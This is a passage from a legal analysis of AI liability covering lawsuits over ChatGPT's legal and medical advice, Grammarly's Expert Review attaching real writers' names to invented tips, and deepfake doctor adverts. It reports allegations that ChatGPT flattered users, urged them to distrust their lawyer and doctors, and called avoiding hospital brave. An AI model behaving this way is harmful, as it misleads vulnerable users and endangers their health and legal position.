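Dela Torre's conversations show how quickly a chat can cross from general legal information into advice that only a lawyer may give. She began with a question about the tone of a letter, which any friend could have answered. ChatGPT then applied the law to her situation by proposing grounds for reopening her case, and the finished motion went further. Each reply followed naturally from the one before, and she never had to ask for a lawyer.

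Eran Kahana, a lawyer who writes for Stanford, has proposed a test based on design. In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026), he argues that the boundary depends on what the company built the system to do and to refuse, not on whether the advice is accurate or carries a disclaimer. In his view, OpenAI built ChatGPT without the necessary refusals. The test is useful because nobody has to decide what a language model knows, and because it puts responsibility on the party that can change the design. But it does not specify how much a system must refuse. A chatbot that declined every question about a user's own lawsuit would satisfy the test but be of little use to someone with a hearing coming up.

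Pierga compares ChatGPT with a human adviser, using a 1980 Minnesota decision on when a person becomes a lawyer's client. The court asked whether someone sought and received legal advice from a lawyer in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. Pierga thinks a human who did what ChatGPT did would probably have met that standard. The comparison is of limited help to Nippon, because the rule requires a lawyer and a reasonable belief on the client's part. OpenAI could argue that nobody reasonably relies on software that warns them not to, much as it persuaded the Georgia court in its defamation case. The broader Illinois definition does not depend on the client's beliefs.

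Courts can deal with a false persona much more easily. Pierga describes a New York hearing in March 2025 at which a man representing himself played a video of a human-looking, AI-generated advocate. The judges stopped it at once and rebuked him for not telling them. They could see the false lawyer, whereas a motion drafted by ChatGPT reaches the judge under the litigant's own name.

### The patients' suits

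The medical cases raise the same issue, but the injuries are far worse and the users or their families are suing. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he had spent years consulting doctors about bowel and pelvic problems and felt that most had brushed him off. He began asking ChatGPT about his health in 2024. When he asked about numbness in his thigh that October, it advised him to see a healthcare provider. Such advice became rarer as he used it more, and by March 2025 it was giving him a dosing schedule for supplements.

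In June 2025 a dizzy spell forced Winters to stop mid-sermon. Emergency workers examined him and thought he was stable. ChatGPT attributed his dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nervous system, and encouraged him to stay in his recliner. It allegedly suggested that his condition would not be serious until he had eight to ten more episodes. It also approved a combination of two antidepressants. On 13 July he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs caused by blood clots. His doctors thought it had developed because he had hardly moved, and one of them wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

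In the complaint's account of these conversations, ChatGPT never claimed to be a doctor, but it told Winters that he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". It said most people, "even doctors", misunderstood his condition. When members of his church urged him to go to hospital, it called his decision to stay at home brave. These statements gave him reasons to trust the chatbot over qualified people, though none was a false credential that a medical board could check against a register.

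ChatGPT did not claim a licence but, if the complaint is accurate, it diagnosed an illness, ruled out others and recommended drugs. Emilie gave almost no medical advice, though it claimed to be licensed. ChatGPT therefore came far closer to practising medicine by Cooley's measure, but a law limited to false credentials would cover only Emilie.

Winters's lawyers use licensing law indirectly. *AI in Health Care*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes a claim of negligence per se, in which a plaintiff uses the breach of a statute to show carelessness. A court will usually ask whether the statute was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from this kind of injury. Winters fits that test well, because medical licensing exists mainly to protect patients from unqualified practitioners. Nippon would fit poorly under the equivalent law in its own case. OpenAI can still answer that the lack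 of a licence did not cause the clots. Winters would have to show that bad advice did, and the company will probably point out that the emergency workers did not send him to hospital that day either. He would reply that they saw him once, while ChatGPT reassured him for five weeks.

CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center, who also represented Garcia, compares ChatGPT to a physician who would be guilty of malpractice. The comparison is good rhetoric, but malpractice usually requires a professional relationship.

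The family of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose, is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's drug advice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that the complaint describes the chatbot's dosing recommendations as unlicensed medical practice. The family also relies on a California provision against AI that appears to give advice from a licensed professional. That claim looks difficult unless something in the conversations implied a licence, because giving detailed advice is not obviously a claim to hold one. In a statement quoted by ABC15, OpenAI called the death "heartbreaking" and said ChatGPT had at first replied that it could not provide guidance on substance abuse. If so, that first reply was the opposite of a claim to expertise, though the family alleges that ChatGPT later gave the guidance anyway.

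In October 2026 the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive. As reported, their accusation that it was "effectively practicing medicine without a license" is based on that schedule and doesn't mention a claimed credential. The suit over a man's mental health crisis that CBS News reported earlier in the year also objects to unlicensed advice.

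Some plaintiffs may not need licensing law. The claims in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) include product liability, negligence under California's business code and "negligent undertaking", which generally applies when someone takes on a task for another person's protection and does it carelessly. This last theory is promising for advice given without a claimed licence, because it depends on what the defendant set out to do and how badly it did it. A chatbot that offers to build a recovery plan and then builds a dangerous one fits the theory reasonably well, although courts would still have to decide that the company undertook the task by supplying the chatbot.

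### What OpenAI said about its own product

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The attorney general's *Complaint* (2026) opens by citing the company's web page for parents and responding, "Not so." That passage disputes OpenAI's description of ChatGPT, not anything the chatbot told users about its own qualifications.

To bring a consumer-protection case about professional competence, a state would need a similar statement by OpenAI about medicine or law. The company has been more careful than DoNotPay was. It has predicted that improving human health will be one of the "defining impacts" of advanced AI, which is too vague to mislead anyone about a diagnosis. When it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the service was meant "to support, not replace, medical care". A regulator could argue that the chatbot's confident replies contradict that description,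 and that consumers judge a product by how it behaves. The FTC's rule that fine print cannot cure a misleading overall impression would help that argument. Still, the case would be harder than one against a company that had promised a robot lawyer.

### People who cannot afford a professional

OpenAI's access-to-justice argument serves its own interests, but the need is real. Pierga notes that people without lawyers brought half of the new cases in the federal appeals courts in 2025, and that many represent themselves because lawyers cost too much. Two studies cited by Kalish found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers. Jonah Perlin, a law professor at Georgetown, told Pierga that on balance AI gives access to people who effectively would not have it otherwise. Some courts agree enough to offer their own chatbots. Alaska's has worked with a legal technology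 company on one, and the federal court in northern New York has a virtual assistant that guides people through its procedures.

The order Nippon wants would be drastic by comparison. It would bar OpenAI from practising law anywhere in Illinois, and the state Supreme Court's definition of practising law could cover almost any useful answer about a user's own eviction or unpaid wages. Most of the people who lost that help would be people without a lawyer.

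The history of licensing also gives some reason to doubt that it has to be so broad. In 1842 New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law, and Indiana's constitution of 1851 gave it to every voter. Kalish writes that lawyers later faced new competition from corporations that did legal work without them, and the 1917 Illinois Act dates from that period. Someone who suspects the profession of protecting its income could reasonably see a ban on chatbot advice as another way of doing so.

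Those who favour limits reply that cheap help is not worth much if it is wrong and nobody answers for it. Perlin warns that AI produces work that looks convincing even when its facts are false, and that people without training are least able to notice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* points out that lawyers are liable for malpractice and that their profession has ways to correct misconduct. ChatGPT users have no equivalent protection, and their opponents may also have to pay for the mistakes.

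The access argument is weaker than it appears in the two best-documented cases. Dela Torre had a lawyer, who told her correctly that she could not reopen her case. Winters was married to a registered nurse, and people around him were urging him to see a doctor. Both allegedly received sound advice from people, which ChatGPT then told them to distrust. A rule against that behaviour would take very little away from poor litigants and patients, because the chatbot could still explain Rule 60(b) or the symptoms of a blood clot. The rule would require OpenAI to stop its model from telling people that a correct letter from their lawyer is manipulation, or that staying away from hospital is brave. Licensing law is a clumsy way to impose such a rule, since it governs who may give advice and these complaints are about what the advice was. Negligence and product liability fit better, but they would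 help Nippon only if a court decided that OpenAI owed a duty of care to its users' opponents.

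## Grammarly's AI feedback under real writers' names: Angwin v. Superhuman

Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist, sued over Grammarly's Expert Review, which gave subscribers writing tips, because her name appeared on tips she had no part in writing. Unlike Emilie and Dr Lee, she is a real person who can claim that a company took her identity. She is relying mainly on a New York law that is more than a century old.

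Superhuman Platform, a San Francisco company, owns Grammarly, a writing assistant with about 40 million daily users. Angwin sued Superhuman in federal court in New York on 11 March 2026, on behalf of herself and everyone else in the United States whose name Grammarly's AI feedback feature had used without consent.

### What subscribers saw

Grammarly added Expert Review to a $12-a-month plan in August 2025. According to Angwin's complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc.* (2026), when a subscriber opened a draft and pressed a button, the software displayed "finding experts to review your piece" and then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin". It described her as an investigative journalist and Pulitzer Prize finalist. Comments under her name appeared beside passages in the draft, with advice such as "Sharpen the opening". Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion "inspired" by her and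 a button that inserted sample text.

The names included the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the technology journalists Kara Swisher and Kashmir Hill, academics such as Shoshana Zuboff, and Julie Brill, a lawyer and former member of the Federal Trade Commission. Some belonged to dead writers, including Carl Sagan and bell hooks. *Grammarly's sloppelganger saga* (Bonifield, 2026) reports that a checkmark appeared beside the names, much like the badge social networks give verified accounts.

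Subscribers could not choose a reviewer. In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, Newton describes failing to summon the version of himself that another reporter had found. He could only click on topic tags the software had generated. Kaitlyn Tiffany of The Atlantic pasted in many of her own articles, and then fake ones from a chatbot, but the software never offered her as a reviewer, according to an extract in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* (2026).

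The advice had little to do with the people it named. Newton got a suggestion to open with sensory imagery such as "a chant echoing off glass towers", attributed to John Carreyrou, who exposed the fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos. According to The Present Age's *Sloppelgängers*, the author Benjamin Dreyer found that the feature produced tips attributed to King even for lorem ipsum, the meaningless Latin that designers use as filler.

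In Angwin's own, more serious example, the software used her name to suggest replacing the factual opening of an investigative article with an anecdote about an invented patient called Laura. Angwin wrote in *Updates from Julia* that "making up lies to insert into a news article is not editing". A reporter who took that advice could lose her job and might blame Angwin.

Grammarly did publish a disclaimer that references to experts were "for informational purposes only" and did not indicate any affiliation or endorsement. Newton found it a few hundred words down a support page, and Bonifield saw a subtle version in the feature's side panel. Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, has since described the disclosures as much more prominent, with one beside every link.

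### A week from exposure to withdrawal

The feature attracted almost no attention for seven months. On 4 March 2026 Wired reported that the feature was offering feedback in the names of dead professors. Two days later The Verge found that it also included several Verge editors. Newton's column followed on 9 March, and Angwin learned from it that she was included too.

On 10 March Superhuman set up an email address for experts who wanted to opt out. This was of limited use because the company had not told anyone they were included and there was no public list. The next day it announced that it would disable the feature, and Angwin filed her suit. Mehrotra told Times Higher Education that the announcement came before the lawsuit (*Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities*, 2026).

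The order of events makes little difference to liability, since taking a product down does not undo seven months of sales. It does show how quickly reputational pressure can work. A week of hostile articles got the product taken down, which Angwin would otherwise have needed an injunction to achieve, but it did not win anyone compensation.

### What Angwin must prove in New York

Section 50 of the New York Civil Rights Law makes it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name, image or voice in advertising or "for the purposes of trade" without their written consent. Section 51 lets that person sue to stop the use and recover damages for their injuries. If the defendant acted knowingly, the jury may add exemplary damages, which are meant to punish.

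A plaintiff therefore has to show that the defendant used her name or another protected part of her identity in New York, for advertising or trade, without her written consent, but she does not have to show that anyone was fooled.

Superhuman can hardly dispute that it used Angwin's name. The comments gave it in full, and the description beside it ruled out any other Julia Angwin. The lack of consent is just as clear, because the company never asked her. Publishing articles on the open web is not written consent to appear in somebody's software. Offering an opt-out address doesn't satisfy the statute either, because the statute requires the company to get her consent first.

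The use must also have happened in New York. Superhuman has an office in New York City, and Angwin alleges that thousands of people in the court's district use its services. Mehrotra said in The Verge's *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me* that the company logged all interactions with the feature but did not tag them by expert. Those logs should show which subscribers saw Angwin's name and perhaps where they were.

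The element open to argument is whether Superhuman used Angwin's name for advertising or trade. The feature's help page illustrated it with the names of King, Tyson and Sagan, which looks like advertising. Angwin does not allege that her name appeared there, so her claim depends mostly on trade. Superhuman put her name inside a product it sold by subscription, and the names distinguished Expert Review from ordinary AI suggestions. That seems enough, but newspapers and books also contain names and are sold for money, and New York does not treat every sale as trade. The company's best defences rely on that exception.

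Sections 50 and 51 protect only living people, so Sagan's heirs could not use them, even though his name was in the company's own promotional screenshots.

Damages may be the weakest part of the case. Angwin alleges that she lost control over the commercial use of her name and was not paid for it, but she was not in the business of licensing it. There is some evidence of a market price. Wes Fenlon, a journalist who was also in Expert Review, wrote in PC Gamer's *First Grammarly cloned me without permission* (2026) that a rival company, GPTZero, later offered him $2,000 to help build an AI reviewer based on his editing. At that rate, the class would need 2,500 members to reach the $5 million that Angwin says is at stake, but her complaint estimates "at least hundreds".

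She has therefore also claimed unjust enrichment, which would make Superhuman give up what it gained. She alleges it earned millions of dollars from subscriptions that included the feature. Superhuman can reply that subscribers were paying for about a dozen tools and that hardly anybody used this one. If so, the share of the revenue that came from the experts' names could be small.

### The parallel claims in California

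Angwin has also brought two claims under California law. The first is a right-of-publicity claim under the state's common law, which is made by judges. It has the usual elements, which are close to New York's, but she must also show that the use injured her.

The second claim is under section 3344 of California's Civil Code, which covers the use of a name "on or in products" as well as in advertising. That wording fits Expert Review better than New York's does, because it doesn't require deciding what counts as trade. But the defendant must have used the name "knowingly", which could be a problem for Angwin. Mehrotra told The Verge that the names "came right from the popular LLMs", the large language models Superhuman bought from other companies. If a model picked the names afresh each time, Superhuman might argue that it never knew it was using Angwin's.

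A jury probably wouldn't find that very convincing. The company knew it had built a feature that put real people's names on AI comments, and it would be odd if having a machine choose the names carried less legal risk than choosing them from a list. It also kept the feature running for several days after the press began naming the people in it. Still, the New York claim is safer for Angwin because it does not require her to prove knowledge.

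Angwin also may not be able to use California law. Schneider (2026) notes in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* that courts usually apply the law of the plaintiff's home state, and Angwin lives in New York. Her lawyers argue that California law should cover the whole class because Superhuman built and distributed the tool from California. If the judge disagrees, a nationwide class would have to be divided among many states' laws, some more favorable to plaintiffs than others. The lawyers seem to have anticipated this, because they also proposed a subclass of New York residents, which would survive such a ruling.

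### Superhuman's defences

Judge John G. Koeltl has the case, according to Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026). No ruling had come to light by early December 2026. Superhuman has said the claims are without merit. Mehrotra left the detailed legal arguments for court, but his interview with The Verge's editor, Nilay Patel, gives a fair idea of the company's position.

Mehrotra mainly argued that the feature attributed ideas to their sources. He said writers want credit when somebody uses their work, and "to attribute you, you have to use your name". One of his vice presidents had earlier told The Verge that the experts appeared because their published work was "publicly available and widely cited".

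This argument has some merit. Stephen King has no claim against a $12 writing guide that tells readers he dislikes adverbs, because the guide is reporting advice he really gave. A Language Log reader similarly pointed out that anyone may apply and refer to Strunk and White's style rules without paying their heirs.

Expert Review did more than report what experts had said. Patel, who had found his own name in the feature, told Mehrotra, "You just made something up and put my name on it." Under Patel's name, the software had advised using more emotional or "stakes-based" words in a headline, which he said he had never told anyone in more than 15 years as an editor. Bonifield found that the source links were often broken or led to unrelated articles. Mehrotra himself agreed that it is very hard to work out how someone edits from their published work, which badly weakens the claim that the comments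 were attributions.

The second defence is that Superhuman told users the suggestions were "inspired by" the experts. The same Language Log reader thought this phrase was a conventional signal that the named person had not authorised the product, and people in film and publishing would probably read it that way. Mehrotra said it was "quite a big stretch" to call the feature impersonation.

Patel pointed out that the claim is about consent, not impersonation. Section 51 requires a company to get written consent before it uses a person's name for trade, and even a fully candid label does not meet that requirement. A soft drink company cannot use a tennis player's name in an advertisement without her consent, even if the advertisement says she has never tasted the drink. The label's wording could still affect how much harm Angwin suffered and whether a jury thinks the company deserves punishment.

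Superhuman could also argue that the feature was informational or expressive. New York courts read "advertising" and "trade" narrowly to protect news and commentary. Angwin's complaint quotes the state's highest court in *Finger v. Omni Publications* on the purpose of section 50, but the plaintiffs in that case lost. A magazine had illustrated an article about fertility research with a photograph of a couple and their six children, and the court found that the picture had a real enough connection to a subject of public interest.

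Expert Review is difficult to fit into that exception, because Grammarly was giving subscribers feedback on their own drafts, not information about Angwin. In *Martinez v. ZoomInfo Technologies Inc* (2022), a data company made a comparable argument under California law, that its use of a woman's identity was "newsworthy", and a federal judge refused to dismiss her claim. An informational defence would be stronger for a tool that summarised what Angwin has written about editing and linked to it.

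In California, Superhuman could also argue that its use was transformative. The state's Supreme Court protects works that add significant creative elements to a person's identity. Schneider recounts the leading case, from 2001, in which an artist sold T-shirts bearing charcoal drawings of the Three Stooges. He lost because the drawings were literal and mainly exploited the comedians' fame. Superhuman would argue that its comments were new text, and so more creative than a faithful drawing. But the text was not about Angwin, and the only part of her identity it used was her name, which the software did not change.

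An AI company has already failed to get a lawsuit dismissed on this ground. Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext* describes the suit that Kyland Young, a former reality-television contestant, brought over Reface, an app that swaps users' faces with those of celebrities. In September 2023 Judge Wesley Hsu refused to dismiss the case and rejected the argument that federal copyright law displaced Young's claim. Superhuman might also raise the copyright argument, since its models learned from published articles. It should fail for a similar reason, because Angwin is complaining about the use of her name, and names can't be copyrighted.

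The last likely defence is that the use was incidental. New York courts excuse a fleeting mention of a person that adds little to a product's value. Mehrotra called the feature "fairly buried" and said it had used nearly everybody's name very few times. Angwin was one of hundreds, and Expert Review would have worked as well without her.

This argument is true of each expert taken separately, but it looks much weaker for all of them together, since without the names there was no feature to sell. John Kaag, a philosophy professor, told Times Higher Education that the company was using "named scholarly authority as a design choice" to make its feedback more credible. Kaag has a stake in the matter, having recorded 30 hours of commentary for a company that built a chatbot with his consent. A class action helps Angwin because it puts all the experts' names in front of the judge.

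### False endorsement under trademark law

Angwin could instead have brought a federal claim under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute. It lets a person sue when a company makes a false or misleading representation that is likely to confuse people about whether she is affiliated with its product or approves of it. Courts call this false endorsement, and celebrities have long sued advertisers for it.

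Superhuman's disclaimer and the words "inspired by" would matter much more to the false endorsement claim under the Lanham Act, which depends on what customers believe, than to the right of publicity claim, which depends on consent. Angwin could answer by pointing to the checkmark and the announcement that Grammarly was finding experts "to review your piece", which suggests that a person will read it. A court might want a survey showing how many subscribers thought she was involved, since some surely realised that Stephen King was not reviewing their writing.

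A big advantage of a federal claim would have been that the same law applied to every class member, wherever they lived, so nobody would have had to choose between New York and California law.

A recent case in the same court suggests why Angwin's lawyers may have left out a Lanham Act claim. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors sued an AI company that had cloned their voices from recordings. In 2025, the judge dismissed their Lanham Act claims but, as Schneider notes, let their right-of-publicity claims proceed. Angwin would have been in a better position than the actors, since her name identifies her to readers in a way that an anonymous narrator's voice does not. But her readers follow journalism, and many Grammarly subscribers may never have heard of her. Subscribers who hadn't could hardly think she was endorsing anything.

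### Why the claim leads straight to Superhuman

Unlike the companies in the other cases, Superhuman has nobody else to blame. Character Technologies blames the users who write its characters, and OpenAI blames Dela Torre for the motions she filed. Superhuman designed the feature, wrote its labels, decided that comments should carry real names and charged for it. The subscriber supplied a draft but did not ask for Angwin and could not have chosen her, and no outsider uploaded a "Julia Angwin" character for Grammarly to host.

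Section 230 should be of little help to Superhuman for the same reason. The only company Superhuman could point to as "another information content provider" is the one that supplied the language model, and Superhuman was at least partly responsible for what the model produced. The statute's exception for intellectual property might also help Angwin, although courts disagree about whether it covers a state right of publicity.

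The one complication is that Superhuman apparently did not pick the names. Mehrotra compared the feature to asking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to recommend the most useful people to review a text and then imitate them. If that is accurate, a model generated Angwin's name, but Superhuman decided to request names and print the results without checking whether the people named had agreed or were alive. A magazine that let a computer choose the celebrities in its advertisements would still be responsible for printing them.

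The model's supplier would be much harder to hold liable, and Angwin did not sue one. She would have to show that the supplier itself used her name for trade, which is difficult when it sells a general model to thousands of customers. The supplier made no promise to Grammarly's subscribers, and her name was one of countless facts its model could produce. A claim that the supplier aided Superhuman would require proof of actual knowledge, which was also the obstacle in Garcia. The supplier would be easier to hold liable if it had helped design Expert Review or had advertised its model as a way to get famous editors.

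More uncomfortably for suppliers, Casey Newton points out that anyone can paste a draft into a chatbot and ask it to edit the way he would, and the chatbot will do so without his permission or a disclaimer. He thinks Expert Review was worse because Grammarly turned this ability into a paid feature built around a list of real people, but he admits the distinction is "narrower than I'd like it to be".

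The distinction does matter legally, however, because when a user types Newton's name, she has chosen the identity and the company is selling her a general tool. The company still earns money from her subscription, so a claim is not impossible, but it would have to overcome strong arguments that the use was incidental and that people are free to ask for a pastiche. In the cases that courts have so far allowed to proceed, the company had a closer connection to the identity. Young alleged that Reface exploited his image, and Lovo had made clones of the actors who sued.

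### Whom the newer replica laws make liable

Several legislatures have recently written laws on AI copies of real people. These laws extend liability, to varying degrees, beyond the company that uses an identity to sell something.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 goes furthest. It covers anyone who uses a person's name, voice or likeness commercially without permission, and anyone who makes a copy of a voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the copy is unauthorised. It also covers anyone who supplies software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce such copies. That would include a service that sells clones of famous singers, but very likely not the provider of a general model, because imitating people is only one of many things its customers do with it.

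California law mostly holds the user of an identity liable. Section 3344 applies to anyone who knowingly uses another person's identity to sell something. According to Schneider, an amendment signed in October 2025 extended the section to AI-made reproductions of a voice or likeness and let courts order the use stopped. A separate California provision on digital replicas of dead celebrities also covers those who produce or distribute the replicas in films and recordings. Neither provision has a rule aimed at toolmakers.

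In December 2025, New York expanded its protection for dead performers and required advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", AI-made figures that do not resemble any identifiable performer. The disclosure duty applies to whoever produces the advertisement and knows that the performer is synthetic, and the newspaper or broadcaster that carries it is not liable. The disclosure rule partly fills a gap in the right of publicity, since it would probably cover a video advertisement presented by an entirely invented Dr Lee, but it would not give viewers who believed him a claim.

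The NO FAKES bill in Congress would create a federal right over digital replicas. Its 2025 version would impose liability on those who make a replica, those who knowingly distribute it, and suppliers of products designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of particular people. Platforms would not be liable for what their users post if they removed it after a complaint, which is a clearer rule for platforms than most state laws provide. But people would have to find a fake before anyone had to act, and the writers had the same complaint about Grammarly's opt-out address.

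These newer rules on replicas would do little for Angwin because they cover copied voices and faces. Expert Review only put a few lines of text beside a typed name, so she has had to rely on the older law, which has always protected names.

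## Fake videos of real doctors that sell health products

Julia Angwin knew whom to sue, because Superhuman had put her name on its product and charged for it. It was less clear whom David Taylor-Robinson, a professor at the University of Liverpool, could sue after an anonymous TikTok account used altered footage of him to sell menopause remedies in 2025. The account's owner, the supplements company and TikTok may all have made money from the videos, but only the owner certainly knew from the start that they were fake.

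### Six weeks on TikTok

On 11 August 2025 a colleague emailed Taylor-Robinson, a specialist in children's health, to ask if he knew he was on TikTok. *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that someone had taken recordings of him at a Public Health England conference and before a parliamentary committee and changed what he said. In the most popular video, the fake Taylor-Robinson described "thermometer leg", supposedly a symptom of menopause in which a woman who gets too hot at night sticks a leg out of bed. He then recommended a probiotic from Wellness Nest, an American supplements company, and mentioned a link in the account's profile.

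The university reported the videos to TikTok, which found no violation. Taylor-Robinson and his children then reported them. A couple of days later TikTok accepted that the videos broke its rules, but it left them up and only stopped recommending them. It banned the account after Full Fact emailed on 24 September, more than six weeks after the colleague's message. By then the thermometer leg video had more than 365,000 views. TikTok blamed a moderating error for the delay.

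The same account had posted eight fake videos of Duncan Selbie, a former chief executive of Public Health England. Full Fact did not publish the total number of videos across all the accounts it found, but the law firm CMS refers to hundreds of videos in *Deepfake 'doctors'* (2026). Similar videos appeared on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube.

The practice extends beyond Britain and beyond one supplements brand. *Dubiose Werbung auf Meta-Plattformen* (Auer, Trell and Brugger, 2025) analyses Facebook and Instagram adverts that used deepfaked doctors to sell food supplements. Science Feedback (2026) reports that in January the news outlet Indicator found dozens of accounts with synthetic doctors, mostly on Meta's services.

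### Following the money to the maker

Taylor-Robinson's strongest claims are against whoever made the videos, since that person deliberately faked his endorsement, but the maker is hard to find. English courts can order a company mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing to disclose what it knows about the wrongdoer, so TikTok might have to hand over an email address, a phone number and some connection records. All of these can be disposable. If they lead to a real person abroad, Taylor-Robinson would still have to enforce an English judgment there, and the maker could open a new account in the meantime.

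The maker may also be an affiliate marketer, who earns a commission by sending customers to a shop. Full Fact found a blog that explained how to earn money from Wellness Nest by making deepfake videos. The blog linked to guides on getting past platforms' detection, choosing whom to impersonate and copying real voices. The Pravda Association's *Fake Doctors* (2026), a brief by Polish fact-checkers, similarly describes a whole business rather than a few individual impostors.

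Some of the links on the accounts contained "?ref=" followed by a code, which shops commonly use to record who sent a customer. If those codes belonged to a commission scheme, the seller's payment records may identify an affiliate whom TikTok cannot. Federal law allows American courts to order disclosure for use in a foreign lawsuit, so Taylor-Robinson could try to get those records. However, he would be paying lawyers in two countries, and the name in the records might be false.

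Wellness Nest told Full Fact that "these affiliate accounts are 100% unaffiliated" with it. In a blog post that July, it had said that it never used AI-generated content, had strict rules for affiliates and was too small to monitor them all. It did not tell Full Fact whether the codes belonged to its scheme or whether it had dropped anyone for posting deepfakes. Full Fact did not establish that the company ran any of the accounts.

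To hold the seller liable, a claimant would generally have to show that the affiliate acted on its behalf, or that it knew about the fakes and took part. Rules against overclaiming help a seller argue that the affiliate did not act on its behalf. Wellness Nest wrote its July post in response to a French newspaper's report about deepfakes that linked to its products, so it knew of the general problem before Taylor-Robinson did. That does not show that it knew about his videos, but a seller that kept paying commissions on traffic from reported fakes would have a poor defence.

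Reports also conflict on whether the company's website sold the products. Full Fact found that it sold such remedies, but *Investigation reveals AI deepfake doctors spreading misinformation and endorsing supplements* (Boucher, 2025) reported that it did not list them. A customer's receipt would show who took the payment.

Full Fact did not identify the software used to make the videos. Even if Taylor-Robinson could name its supplier, he would have to show that the supplier did more than sell a tool with lawful uses. In 1988 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to hold Amstrad responsible for people who copied music on its twin-cassette recorders, even though the company had advertised how well they copied tapes. A firm that advertised ready-made clones of famous doctors would be easier to sue.

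### When a platform must act

Of the possible defendants, only TikTok is both wealthy and easy to find. The hosting exemption in Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act protects a platform from liability for illegal material uploaded by a user if the platform does not know about the material and removes it promptly once it does. In the United States, Section 230 generally protects a platform even after a complaint. Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca (2026) point out in *When Hosting Becomes Doing* that the EU exemption does not itself create liability. Even if the exemption does not apply, a doctor must still show that the video is unlawful under another law, such as defamation.

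The UK kept the exemption in its 2002 e-commerce regulations, according to the law firm FSP's *ECJ clarification when smaller platforms risk losing the hosting exemption*. Taylor-Robinson could argue that TikTok lost it in August, when the university complained. TikTok might reply that a report of a broken community guideline is not notice of an unlawful act, so complainants should say which law the video breaks and why. The EU's Act makes this easier by requiring services to accept notices of illegal content. A notice counts as knowledge of the illegal content if a careful reader could see that it is illegal without detailed legal analysis.

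Removing one fake video does little if copies keep appearing. Eckart von Hirschhausen, a German physician and television presenter, sued over deepfakes of himself and won a ruling on this point in March 2025. The Frankfurt Higher Regional Court held that a host notified of a fake must also block equivalent posts without a second notice, according to MTR Legal's *Host provider must block deepfake video*. The ruling came in urgent proceedings and covers versions of a fake that the host already knows about, so an entirely new video of the same doctor would probably need a new complaint.

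In September 2026 a lower court in the same city went much further. The claimants were Finanzfluss, a German financial education company, and its co-founder Thomas Kehl, whose face and name scammers had used to promote investments. Kehl is not a doctor, but he had the same problem as Taylor-Robinson. The company reported more than 250 fakes to Meta in a single month and had to assign a full-time employee to reporting them (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026, *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption*). Some posts stayed up for as long as 62 days (Stan, 2026, *German court rules Meta liable for scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*).

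The Frankfurt Regional Court rejected Meta's argument that it was a neutral host, because Meta's advertising auction and feed algorithms decide what people see. The court ordered Meta to stop distributing the fakes, disclose the views and revenue they had produced, and compensate both claimants. Rijo (2026), in *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad*, reports that the court rejected the more broadly worded requests and kept those tied to concrete examples. The amount of damages is undecided, and Meta can appeal.

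The disclosure order could be particularly useful to a doctor, who usually doesn't know how many people saw a fake or how much anyone earned from it. Without those figures, she can hardly calculate her loss.

The judges relied on a June 2026 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union about Coyote, a service that relays drivers' alerts about roadside checks. The court held that a service may lose the hosting exemption if its algorithm controls how and in what order people see users' information. The law firm Linklaters considers the exemption largely gone in *The end of the hosting defence as we know it*. Matheson reads the ruling more narrowly in *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, noting that a service can still be neutral when it recommends videos to suit users' preferences.

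Matheson's reading seems safer until higher courts apply the ruling to social media. Under that reading, platforms could still be liable for paid adverts, since they sell the placement. TikTok's liability for ordinary videos is less certain. It could evidently control the reach of Taylor-Robinson's videos, because it removed them from recommendations while leaving them online. British courts do not have to follow the EU court's recent rulings, but may take them into account.

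In August 2026 a US federal judge allowed Mike Huckabee, the former governor of Arkansas, to proceed with a lawsuit against Meta over Facebook adverts that made him appear to endorse gummies containing CBD, a cannabis compound (MediaPost, *Meta Must Face Huckabee Suit Over Fake CBD Endorsements*, 2026).

Regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including from fraudulent content, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Revera's *Poland Seeks a €250 Million Fine Against Meta from the European Commission* describes a request under these rules that followed fake adverts featuring two Polish public figures. In the UK, the Online Safety Act requires services to tackle fraud by their users, and Ofcom, the regulator, can fine them up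 to 10% of worldwide revenue. A large fine might persuade a platform to hire more moderators, but the impersonated doctor would not receive any of it.

### The Russmedia ruling on personal data

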